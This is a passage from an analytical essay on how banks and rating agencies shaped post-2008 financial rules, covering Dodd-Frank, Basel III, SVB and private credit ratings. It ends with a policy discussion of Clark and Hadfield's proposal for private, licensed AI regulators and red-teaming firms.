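He attributes this to timing. Before an agency proposes a rule, its staff have committed to very little, and a firm can meet with the people drafting it. By the time comment letters arrive, the agency has already built its case for a particular rule. The small banks had the same problem with Basel II because they learned of the plans after the Committee had done most of the work.

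The study cannot prove that the meetings caused the gains. Investors may simply have been relieved that a rule was mild, and firms that seek meetings may differ from their rivals in ways Libgober could not measure. The study could also understate the effect, because one company's lobbying may help the competitors it is compared with. A company can gain without harming the public. Dodd-Frank told the Fed to limit the fees that shops pay on debit cards, and the Fed decided that PayPal and American Express did not run debit card networks, which spared them rules that Visa and Mastercard had to follow. Libgober thinks the decision was arguably good for competition.

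Other research supports this, with varying strength. *Participatory Inequality* (2024), by Libgober and seven others, analysed more than 260,000 comments on Dodd-Frank rules and found that wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success in changing the text. An earlier working paper, *Lobbying with Lawyers*, estimated that banks that had taken part in the Fed's rule-making gained $7 billion in excess share returns. Equitable Growth's *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?* reports the working paper's most striking number, that the 30 firms whose comments the final Volcker rule cited beat other banks by 8.2 percent in the first hour, but the difference was not statistically significant and deserves little weight.

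Debit card fees also show what happens when a regulated industry faces opponents with money. Banks had been collecting an average of 44 cents per purchase, and retailers lobbied hard to cut the fee. In December 2010 the Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents. After the banks protested, the Fed set the cap at about 21 cents plus a small percentage of the purchase, nearly double its proposal but still about half of what banks had been charging.

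### Citigroup's text becomes law

Citigroup's lobbyists helped write a bill about one section of Dodd-Frank, the swaps push-out rule. The rule let insured banks keep swaps of interest payments and currencies, but made them move commodity swaps, equity swaps and many credit default swaps into separate companies.

The New York Times reported in May 2013 that the House bill closely followed the bank's recommendations. Two paragraphs were copied almost word for word, with two words made plural by lawmakers, according to NHPR, the New Hampshire station. The bill had already passed the House Financial Services Committee 53 to 6 over the Treasury's objections, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013). Daniel Kildee, a Democrat from Michigan, had voted for it in committee without being told who had drafted it. He voted against it on the House floor that October, but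 it passed 292 to 122.

The Senate never voted on the bill by itself. In December 2014 its language reappeared in a spending bill of about 1,600 pages needed to keep the government open. The House passed the spending bill 219 to 206, according to MapLight's *Representatives Voting for Dodd-Frank Rollback Receive Millions from Top Wall Street Banks* (2014), and President Obama signed it on 16 December. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had lobbied members of Congress himself, which, according to American Banker's *Why Citi May Soon Regret Its Big Victory on Capitol Hill*, undercut the claim that big banks hardly cared about the change.

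Citigroup defended itself in a letter to two Democratic critics, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Congressman Elijah Cummings. Howard (2015), a lawyer for the bank, argued that splitting a customer's swaps between two companies made them riskier. Suppose a customer owes the bank $10 million on an interest-rate swap and the bank owes the customer $8 million on an oil swap. If both contracts are with the same company, only the $2 million difference is at stake when one side fails. If the law requires the contracts to be with different companies, the debts no longer cancel out, and the customer may have to put up more collateral.

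The letter also cites Barney Frank and Ben Bernanke, whose views were awkward for the bank's critics. Frank, after whom Dodd-Frank is partly named, had said that the section added no protection and that he had accepted it because the act needed 60 votes in the Senate. Bernanke doubted that it made a banking group safer. Even after the change, swaps on pooled debts, the kind that had ruined AIG, had to stay outside the insured bank unless the bank used them to hedge. Cleary Gottlieb's *Pres. Obama Signs Bill Enacting Significant Amendments to Swaps Push-Out Requirements* (2014) explains that the amendment also corrected an oversight in the original act, which had given an exception to insured banks but not to the American branches of foreign banks. The Fed had already fixed this by rule.

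Opponents answered that the main attraction for banks was cheap funding. Depositors accept low interest because the government insures their deposits, so a bank that trades derivatives itself gets a subsidy that its affiliates do not. MapLight added that four banks controlled more than 90 percent of the market, which makes it hard to believe Citigroup's claim that the change mattered much to small banks.

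The arguments for and against the change are more evenly balanced than the story of the 70 lines suggests, but the way it passed is harder to defend. Howard complained that Congress had inserted the original section at the last minute with little debate. The committees debated the replacement more thoroughly, but it became law in a bill that members could not reject without shutting down the government. A veteran lobbyist told NHPR that it doesn't matter where the words come from, because the member who proposes them has to defend them. That argument holds only if members know whose words they are. Lobbyists do not have to disclose the text they supply, and in this case members learned of it from leaked documents.

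### Basel III: the forecasts and the results

Banks and regulators also contested the international rules. Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed on in 2010, raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer that banks can use only if they restrict dividends and bonuses. The biggest banks had to hold up to 2.5 percentage points more.

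In June 2010 the IIF, the big banks' lobby, forecast that the reforms would leave the combined output of the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent smaller by 2015 than it would otherwise have been, with more than nine million fewer jobs. That meant growth would be roughly 0.6 percentage points lower each year. In December a group of central bank economists working for the Committee estimated that growth would be 0.03 points lower each year for about eight years, a twentieth of the IIF's annual figure.

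Part of the gap arose innocently, because the IIF had modelled the stricter draft of December 2009, which the Committee later softened, and had counted other reforms as well. But the two sides also disagreed about who would pay for the extra capital. The IIF assumed that banks would have to sell many new shares quickly to investors who would demand high returns, and so would charge borrowers much more. The official economists expected banks to build up capital slowly, largely from profits, and to raise loan rates by less than 0.2 percentage points.

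The official forecast looks much more accurate than the industry's, though nobody can observe the economy that would have existed without Basel III. Banks met most of the capital requirement by keeping profits, and American unemployment fell from about 9 percent in 2011 to 5 percent in 2015. The euro area did badly for a few years, but mostly because of government debt. A regulator with only the industry's forecast would have had good reason to back down.

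The banks got more of what they wanted on liquidity. The Committee's new liquidity rule required a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In January 2013, after banks had argued that the 2010 version would sharply reduce lending, the Committee relaxed it. It let banks count some shares, lower-rated company bonds and mortgage securities, lowered the assumed withdrawal rate for the most stable insured deposits from 5 percent to 3 percent, and gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. American regulators adopted a stricter version, which excluded mortgage securities without government backing and took full effect in 2017.

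Large banks lost other fights in Washington. In 2014 American regulators required the eight biggest groups to fund at least 5 percent of all their assets with capital, and 6 percent in their insured banks, compared with an international minimum of 3 percent. This leverage rule did not depend on the riskiness of the assets or on banks' own models. The next year the Fed set surcharges of up to 4.5 percent for the same eight groups, well above the Basel figures.

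According to the Fed's 2017 stress test report, common equity at the largest American banks rose from 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5 percent in early 2017, an increase of more than $750 billion in capital. At the end of 2009, large international banks held on average 83 percent of the liquid assets that the draft rule would have required. By 2018 they held more than 130 percent of the requirement, though the looser definition adopted in 2013 explains some of that increase. It would be very hard to argue that the banks wrote their own rules when they had to find $750 billion in capital.

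### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank applied its strictest supervision to every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks disliked the threshold, and they had a reasonable case. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led much of the post-crisis work, suggested in 2014 raising it to about $100 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $40 billion in assets in March 2015, when its chief executive, Greg Becker, wrote to a Senate committee asking Congress to set a much higher threshold for strict supervision. He wrote that SVB's risks were low and that strict supervision would restrict its lending "without any meaningful corresponding reduction in risk". The bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next few years, according to the news site The Lever. In May 2018 Congress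 raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and let the Fed decide which rules to keep for banks above $100 billion. Barney Frank, who had by then joined the board of Signature Bank, also supported a higher threshold. Signature failed two days after SVB.

In 2019 the Fed used its discretion to relax most of the rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) then grew from $71 billion to more than $200 billion in two years, as start-ups deposited the money they raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose fast in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion. Requests to withdraw another $100 billion were waiting the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Until that day Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive,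 sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff supervised SVB, although bankers on such boards have no say in supervision.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of SVB's failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first. He also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and were too slow to make it fix them, and that the Fed's response to the 2018 law had weakened the rules and made supervisors less assertive. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

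The Fed calculated in its review that under the liquidity rule as it stood before 2019, SVB would have been 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The bank would therefore have had to act months earlier. Bill Nelson, chief economist of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for big banks, had concluded from public filings that SVB would have passed. Greg Feldberg of Yale, who also used public data, concluded that it would have failed. The Fed's calculation deserves more trust because the Fed had the bank's confidential records.

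The old rules would have done less about the underlying losses. They would have taken about $1.9 billion of unrealised bond losses out of SVB's capital, but neither they nor the new rules counted another $15 billion or so of losses on bonds that SVB had promised to hold until they were repaid. A stress test would not have helped much either, because the Fed's scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall. A rule designed for 30 days of withdrawals could not have protected SVB from a run that would have taken most of its deposits in two days.

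Randal Quarles rejected Barr's conclusion about the 2019 changes. Neither man was neutral, since Quarles had led those changes and Barr was about to propose stricter rules. A later independent review by the consulting firm Starling found that divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks had weakened supervision, according to the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* (证券时报, 2026). Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post and is easing capital rules, has responded by making named individuals responsible for decisions that committees used to take.

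The evidence suggests that the old rules would have made SVB somewhat sounder and its supervisors quicker to act, but there is a fair chance that it would have failed anyway. SVB played a modest part in changing the rules, since dozens of other banks and many legislators wanted the same law. How far Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter rules mattered more than the fact that it raised it. Under the $100 billion threshold that Tarullo suggested, SVB would have become subject to those rules in 2021, two years before it failed.

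### The last Basel package, 2023 to 2026

In 2017 the Basel Committee finished its post-crisis work by limiting how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets could no longer fall below 72.5 percent of the figure given by the standard method. American regulators published their version in July 2023, four months after SVB's collapse, and it would also end the use of internal models for loan losses. They estimated that capital requirements would rise by 16 percent on average for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and by about 19 percent for the largest.

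The banks campaigned against the plan with unusual publicity. They ran television advertisements, some of them during American football games, saying that it would make mortgages and small business loans more expensive, and they threatened to sue. Much of the criticism, though, came from groups that don't usually side with banks. Housing and civil rights groups objected to higher requirements for mortgages with small deposits, and renewable energy developers objected to a rule that would have quadrupled the risk weight on a common way of financing wind and solar farms. In September 2024 Barr accepted these points, among others, and announced a revised plan that would raise requirements for the biggest banks by 9 percent. The regulators never formally proposed it. Donald Trump won the election that November, and Barr gave up the supervision post in February 2025.

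In March 2026 the three banking agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued new ones, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would cut requirements by about 5 percent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (中财网, 2026). So a large bank that needed $100 billion of capital in 2023 would need about $119 billion under the first plan, $109 billion under the second and $95 billion under the third. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to adopt the final rules before the end of the year, Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman*.

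The banks lobbied heavily against the 2023 plan, and the third plan gives them more than defeating it would have, because it lowers capital requirements below where they started. It is as hard to tell whether their lobbying caused this as it was for Basel II. An election replaced the officials in charge, and voters are entitled to choose regulators who think banks already have enough capital. Objections from housing groups and energy developers explain why the first plan changed, but not why the third lowers requirements that far.

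The banks have since disagreed over a related rule, the Fed's formula for the surcharge on the largest groups, which the agencies also want to revise. In June, JPMorgan and Bank of America objected to a change in the formula that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported, according to Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*. The regulators at least heard two sides, but both were giant banks arguing over how to share the relief.

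Other post-crisis rules are loosening too. In late 2025 regulators eased the leverage rule that banks had fought unsuccessfully in 2014. The Fed plans to raise the size thresholds for stricter capital rules, and banks hope it will tie the thresholds to economic growth, as Bautzer (2026) reports in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*. If the thresholds rose automatically, banks would no longer need to ask for increases, as SVB did in 2015.

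The change that most affects who does the measuring was to the Fed's annual stress test. The Fed uses the test to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and sets part of the bank's capital requirement accordingly. It had always kept its models largely secret so that banks could not arrange their business to suit them. Trade groups sued in December 2024, arguing that a requirement worth billions should not rest on a formula that the public had no chance to question. On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6 to 1 to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

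Outsiders may well find mistakes in the Fed's stress-test models, as they did in the first Basel plan, but banks will also know what the test rewards. The Fed keeps control of the estimates, whereas supervisors accepted German banks' own figures for default risk. But those banks also changed which loans they made once their capital requirements depended on a known formula. If every bank has studied the stress test in advance, banks could adjust their lending in the same way without misreporting any numbers.

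## Rating agencies and the rules written after the crisis, 2010 to 2026

After the mass downgrades, the rating agencies had few defenders in Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to lawsuits, asked the SEC to consider taking the choice of agency away from bond sellers, told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, and required the SEC to examine every agency each year. In the market for asset-backed securities, where the crisis began, the exposure to lawsuits lasted less than a day.

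### The Ford letter

A company that sells securities to the American public must register them with the SEC and describe them in a prospectus. If the prospectus quotes an expert, such as the auditor who checked the accounts, the expert must consent in writing, and investors can then sue the expert over a misleading statement without proving intent to mislead. The expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. An SEC rule had exempted recognised rating agencies from both the consent requirement and this liability since 1982. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption on 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the act.

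The agencies refused to consent. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, S&P, Moody's, Fitch and the smaller agency DBRS all withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. Sellers of ordinary company bonds could leave the rating out. But another SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are made from pooled loans, to disclose the rating if the sale depended on getting one, as nearly every such sale did. Without the agency's consent, these sellers could not print the rating, and omitting it broke the disclosure rule.

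Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, and at least one other seller reportedly did the same. On 22 July the SEC's staff told Ford in a letter that for six months they would not recommend enforcement action against a seller that left the rating out. Ford went ahead with its sale. In November the agencies were still refusing to let sellers include their ratings, and the SEC staff extended the promise "pending further notice", explaining that without it nobody could sell registered asset-backed securities.

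The promise was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform and other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it, arguing that it contradicted the plain words of the act.

The agencies had a serious argument against legal liability. An auditor vouches for accounts that someone can check today, while a rating is a forecast, which can be careful and still turn out wrong. One bad deal could also cost an agency far more than its fee. But auditors, too, risk losing far more than their fees, and a court would not have had to judge the forecast. It could have asked whether the agency followed its own model and published standard, the test that Griffin and Tang applied to CDOs.

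The agencies defeated the rule by refusing to supply the ratings that other rules required in prospectuses, rather than through that argument or a campaign in Congress. The SEC gave way the same day. The refusal worked because all the agencies took part. A single agency willing to accept the liability could have taken the whole market. The SEC could have let the market stay shut until an agency gave in, or watched sellers move to private sales, where buyers get less protection, but both choices were unattractive in 2010. The agencies kept their immunity, and prospectuses no longer included the ratings.

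S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million, to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states over the agencies' ratings from before the crisis. Those cases used laws against fraud and deception that predated the crisis.

### Senator Franken's board

Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted to stop sellers from choosing their rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for his plan, under which a board supervised by the SEC, with investors in the majority, would pick the agency that first rated each new security made from pooled debts. The seller would still pay the agency. Some people now propose that AI companies likewise pay for their auditors but not choose them.

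The negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills replaced the board with a study. The wording still favoured Franken's proposal, because it required the SEC to set up an assignment system unless it "determines an alternative system would better serve the public interest", as quoted in the law firm Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. The SEC had two years to report and took almost two and a half. Its file on the study records meetings with Moody's, Fitch, two smaller agencies and Franken himself.

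The staff report of December 2012 compared three options: assigning agencies, changing how agencies are paid, and strengthening an existing programme that gave rival agencies the data to publish an unrequested second opinion. It recommended a round table to discuss them, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the round table in May 2013 and has not adopted an assignment system since.

Assignment by a board would have ended ratings shopping and removed an agency's reason to match a rival's lenient assumptions. The main objection is that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. The board could reward accuracy, but it would have little evidence to judge by for years, because defaults on highly rated tranches are slow to appear. Some investors might also treat an agency chosen by an official board as officially endorsed. A trial in one part of the market would have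 shown how serious these problems were, but nobody ran one. The agencies didn't need to win the argument, because the system they preferred continued for as long as the SEC made no decision.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress was more decisive about the rules that gave ratings their legal force. The Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains that each federal agency had to find every reference to ratings in its regulations and substitute its own standard. White had recommended much the same. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency dropped ratings from its 1936 test, so a national bank must now judge for itself whether a bond's issuer can pay. Bank regulators replaced ratings of pooled debts with a formula that uses the size of the cushion below a tranche and the share of loans already in trouble. The SEC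 removed ratings from its rules for brokers' capital and for money market funds.

Some habits changed as a result. Companies whose two main ratings fell on either side of the investment-grade line used to buy a third, usually from Fitch, to break the tie. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies did this less after Dodd-Frank, and that the third rating had much less effect on their interest rates. *Credit ratings and management earnings forecasts* (2025) found that bond prices responded more to companies' own profit forecasts after the Comptroller's rule, which suggests that investors were looking at more than the rating.

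Ratings stayed in use wherever Congress's order did not apply, and sometimes where it did. Many pension funds and bond indexes still use the investment-grade cutoff. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve used ratings from the major agencies as a quick test for which companies' bonds it would buy in the pandemic. Banks outside the United States still use ratings under the Basel rules.

The largest gap is insurance. States regulate American insurers, and an order to federal agencies did not bind state regulators. The states coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose staff can grade bonds themselves but rarely do. An agency's rating automatically determines the capital category of about 80 percent of insurers' fixed-income securities, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).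 Life insurers alone own roughly 30 percent of American corporate bonds.

### Annual examinations

Dodd-Frank set up an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year and publish the findings. In 2012 the office's director said in an SEC release that the oversight was "having a positive effect".

A year later the examiners found that five smaller agencies and one of the three large ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four of the smaller agencies had not separated their analysts from their sales staff, as Carrier Management (2013) reported. The SEC did not name the firms, so investors could not tell from its findings which agencies had departed from their methods.

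The examiners can check whether an agency follows its method, but not whether the method is good, because the 2006 ban on regulating the substance of ratings still applies. Their work has led mostly to cases about procedure as a result. In September 2024, for example, six agencies paid a total of more than $49 million for failing to keep their employees' messages.

The SEC can do more when a rating agency needs its approval. Egan-Jones, a small agency, lost its registration to rate asset-backed and government securities in 2013 after overstating its experience, and applied to regain it in October 2025. The SEC replied that the application raised questions about whether the firm had the resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). Egan-Jones's chief executive,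 Sean Egan, answered that the firm took its regulatory duties seriously.

In March 2026 the SEC also refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule that bars an agency from rating a client that supplies 10 percent or more of its revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that the firm criticised the decision and said the problem arose because one client requested an unusually large number of ratings. The SEC turned down the registration in August. Egan-Jones responded with a plan to get it eventually and said asset managers, insurers and banks still relied on its work. The firm is still allowed to rate companies, including for insurers.

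### Whether ratings improved

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that then did not default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. The researchers attribute this to agencies protecting their reputations by rating harshly when they fear blame. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

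Defaults fell as the economy recovered after 2010, which by itself would make some warnings look false. The researchers tested whether the business cycle explained the effect and still found it. A larger limitation is that they studied company bonds, which the agencies had rated fairly well before the crisis, so the results are weak evidence about mortgage securities and CDOs.

Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants*, found that companies' financial figures explained their ratings better after the act. They had predicted this because an agency that expects regulators or courts to question a rating will prefer evidence it can show them. A rating based on published accounts is easier to defend, but it gives investors little new information because they have already read the accounts.

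### Mortgage securities without ratings

Insurance regulators tried replacing ratings before Dodd-Frank passed. In 2009, when downgrades of mortgage securities were about to raise insurers' capital requirements steeply, the NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities without a government-linked guarantee. It hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each one, and a year later BlackRock did the same for securities backed by commercial property. Because the regulator chose the modeller, sellers could not shop around for a more favourable estimate.

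The NAIC also changed the purpose of the capital from covering unexpected losses to covering expected ones. Suppose an insurer had written a $100 mortgage security down to $60, and the model predicted that it would pay back $60. Because the insurer expected no further loss, the security went into the safest category and needed about 24 cents of capital. With a CCC rating it would have needed more than $12. The 24 cents left almost nothing to cover losses beyond the prediction, and a security that has already lost 40 percent of its value can easily lose more.

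In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) estimate the capital relief at more than $18 billion. By 2015 mortgage securities made up 40 percent of insurers' high-yield (below investment-grade) assets, mainly because insurers had stopped selling the ones that agencies downgraded. The pattern was strongest among insurers short of capital, according to the paper's published version.

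There was a case for relief in 2009. It spared insurers from selling securities in a panic, and Ospina and Uhlig found that many holders of mortgage securities eventually recovered most of their money. But the relief continued after the panic ended. Although the reform removed the conflict of interest in issuer-pays ratings, it produced a weaker rule than the one it replaced.

### Private ratings of private loans

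For their other bonds, insurers still depended on ratings, and from 2021 each step on the rating scale mattered more. The old rules had six categories, so an insurer needed the same capital for an AAA bond as for one rated A−, six steps lower. That rewarded insurers for buying the riskiest bonds in each category. The NAIC's new schedule has twenty categories. The capital charge for AAA and A− bonds had been 0.39 percent. It fell to 0.16 percent for AAA and rose to 1.02 percent for A−.

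An insurer could reduce its charges by buying safer bonds or by getting a more lenient rating. A private letter rating goes only to the client and the regulators, but it counts the same as a public one. Life insurers held $478 billion of privately rated investments in 2025, ten times as much as in 2017, when the NAIC proposed the new schedule, according to *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper. Much of this is private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks.

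International bodies began to warn about these ratings in 2025. In October the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (2025), on insurers' shift into riskier and more opaque assets. The BIS warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give better grades, according to Harris and Healy's *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025). Officials in Basel were also concerned that private-credit ratings escape the post-2008 safeguards for pooled debts, which typically require more than one independent rating, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025). In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates national financial authorities, urged them to share how they supervise the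 use of private ratings.

An NAIC report compared the grades its staff had given 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were 2.7 notches higher on average, and 3 notches higher when they came from a small agency. In 17 cases the difference moved a security from below investment grade to investment grade, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. After the industry objected, the NAIC took the report down in May 2025 for "further editorial work" and had not republished it a year later. The sample probably exaggerates the typical gap, since an insurer content with the NAIC's grade had little reason to seek another. But it is good evidence that insurers could escape a bad grade by paying for a better one.

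Other researchers have since found gaps in larger samples. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bonds that the same company had outstanding in the same quarter. The capital charge was 1.9 percentage points lower on the privately rated ones, even after adjusting for collateral and other terms. Insurers that the 2021 schedule hit hardest bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. On paper the schedule made insurers' portfolios safer, but correcting for the inflated ratings removes about half of the improvement. German banks had responded to Basel II in much the same way, except that they produced the favourable estimates themselves.

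Drexler and Polacek found that between 2020 and 2025, privately rated bonds defaulted more often than public ones with the same grade. The difference was equivalent to one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. They also found that investors receive part of the extra interest on these bonds because the bonds are hard to sell, so studies that infer hidden risk from interest rates alone will overstate it. The insurers paid for these ratings themselves, so charging investors does not remove the conflict of interest when the investors' own capital requirements depend on the grade.

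The agencies have disputed the research, most fully in reply to a paper by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. The researchers found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, and that correct ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital. Morningstar DBRS called the conclusions "severely flawed", according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar both said they apply the same standards to public and private ratings.

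In a reply published by KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that the study counts accounting write-downs instead of defaults and treats a one-dollar write-down like one of several million dollars. The study's strongest results come from bonds rated below investment grade, which make up about a tenth of private ratings, but it applies a two-notch correction to all private ratings. Even if its estimate of the missing capital is right, the amount is about 0.5 percent of the industry's capital.

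The objection about write-downs is fair, but Drexler and Polacek counted defaults and found the larger gap among investment-grade bonds, where KBRA sees the weakest evidence. KBRA has a stronger argument about size. The sum is small for the industry as a whole, although at some insurers owned by investment firms, more than 20 percent of rated credit is privately rated. *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026), from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, also found that insurers with more private debt were no weaker financially than their peers. But most of this evidence comes from years without a long recession, and pre-crisis CDO ratings also looked adequate until house prices fell.

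The NAIC has moved slowly towards checking ratings itself. Since 2022 insurers have had to send it the agency's reasoning for each private rating. In August 2024 it gave its staff the power, starting in January 2026, to challenge ratings they think unreasonable. Drexler and Polacek say the power took effect then, but KBRA (2026) said in June that its start had been delayed. The NAIC is also working on a way to test agencies' accuracy and possibly bar those with persistent problems, and has asked the industry to comment.

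In September the NAIC turned to tighter solvency rules for insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, including new checks on ratings (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). A month later Moody's warned that the credit risk of rated note feeders was untested (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*). These funds repackage stakes in private loans as rated notes so that insurers need less capital to hold them. Moody's may well be right, but it also has a commercial reason to say so, since smaller agencies have won most of the growth in insurers' ratings.

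## How the 2008 comparison entered AI policy, 2019 to 2025

Writers on AI policy cited the rating agencies as a warning before the dispute over private credit began. In December 2019, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that private firms regulate AI companies for a fee paid by those companies. Clark and Hadfield therefore had to explain why these firms would not fail as the rating agencies had. In 2023, when the heads of AI companies began advising legislators on rules for their own products, critics used the same history against them.

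### Regulators for hire

Clark and Hadfield started from the gap between what companies and governments could spend. In 2017 Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Governments facing such a gap tend to let companies regulate themselves. Clark and Hadfield rejected self-regulation because nobody can hold a company politically accountable for the rules it sets for itself.

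In their system, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. Each regulator works out its own methods, which might include monitoring data from the cars, demanding changes to the software or imposing fines. The regulators compete on price and efficiency. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

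Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026), a longer version for a law journal, applies this to the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date after which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. A panel of experts would grant licences based on whether a company's testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain listed toxins. The panel would replace this general standard with more precise ones as it learned.

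Clark and Hadfield blame the rating agencies' failure on a lack of supervision and immunity from lawsuits. They propose a supervisor with enough money and independence to check results, limits on market share so that two firms cannot dominate as Moody's and S&P do, and a believable threat to withdraw a licence. Regulators could never believably threaten the rating agencies this way, because they had written ratings into too many rules to do without them. The SEC's retreat within a day on the Ford bonds supports this diagnosis.

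The limit on market share is the weakest of these remedies. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch won business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. In private credit, the small agencies have given the more generous ratings. Clark and Hadfield cite similar evidence that S&P issued more optimistic ratings than its competitors after errors damaged its reputation. They answer that competition is safe as long as the government measures the results.

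Governments can measure results for cars because accidents are common enough to count. Disasters caused by AI models would be rare. Suppose the government wants each model to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing one, and a lenient private regulator approves 20 models whose true risk is 1 in 100. In about four years out of five, nothing would go wrong, and the private regulator's record would look perfect. AAA ratings had the same problem during the housing boom. The expert panel in the biological weapons example would therefore be judging the quality of the tests, which is harder than counting accidents and easier for the firms being judged to dispute.

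The paper also concedes that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. A private regulator with three customers could not afford to lose one. The rating agencies were in a similar position once a few Wall Street banks supplied most of their mortgage business.

Their other warning comes from aviation. Before 2004, manufacturers paid the engineers who certified aircraft parts for the US aviation regulator, but the engineers reported to the regulator. A reform then put the manufacturers in charge of them. Government auditors later found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software flaws that some Boeing employees had noticed and, according to press reports, had been discouraged from raising. Clark and Hadfield argue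 that an outside firm would not have faced orders from Boeing's managers, but such a firm would still have needed Boeing's business.

They are more hopeful about medical devices. Five countries accept a single audit by a private firm that the manufacturer pays, and officials attend some of the audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that the scheme is convenient for manufacturers, but it was too early to tell whether it made devices safer.

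Hadfield and Clark both had ties to the industry. Hadfield also listed OpenAI as an affiliation in the first version, and Clark has since co-founded Anthropic. The first version suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become a start-up selling regulatory services. The proposal is much stricter than what most AI companies were asking for in 2019, since it would make oversight compulsory and leave the goals to governments. But the regulated company would still pick the firm that judges it, which is the part of the rating agencies' arrangement that Senator Franken had tried to remove.

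### The licence and the bank chief

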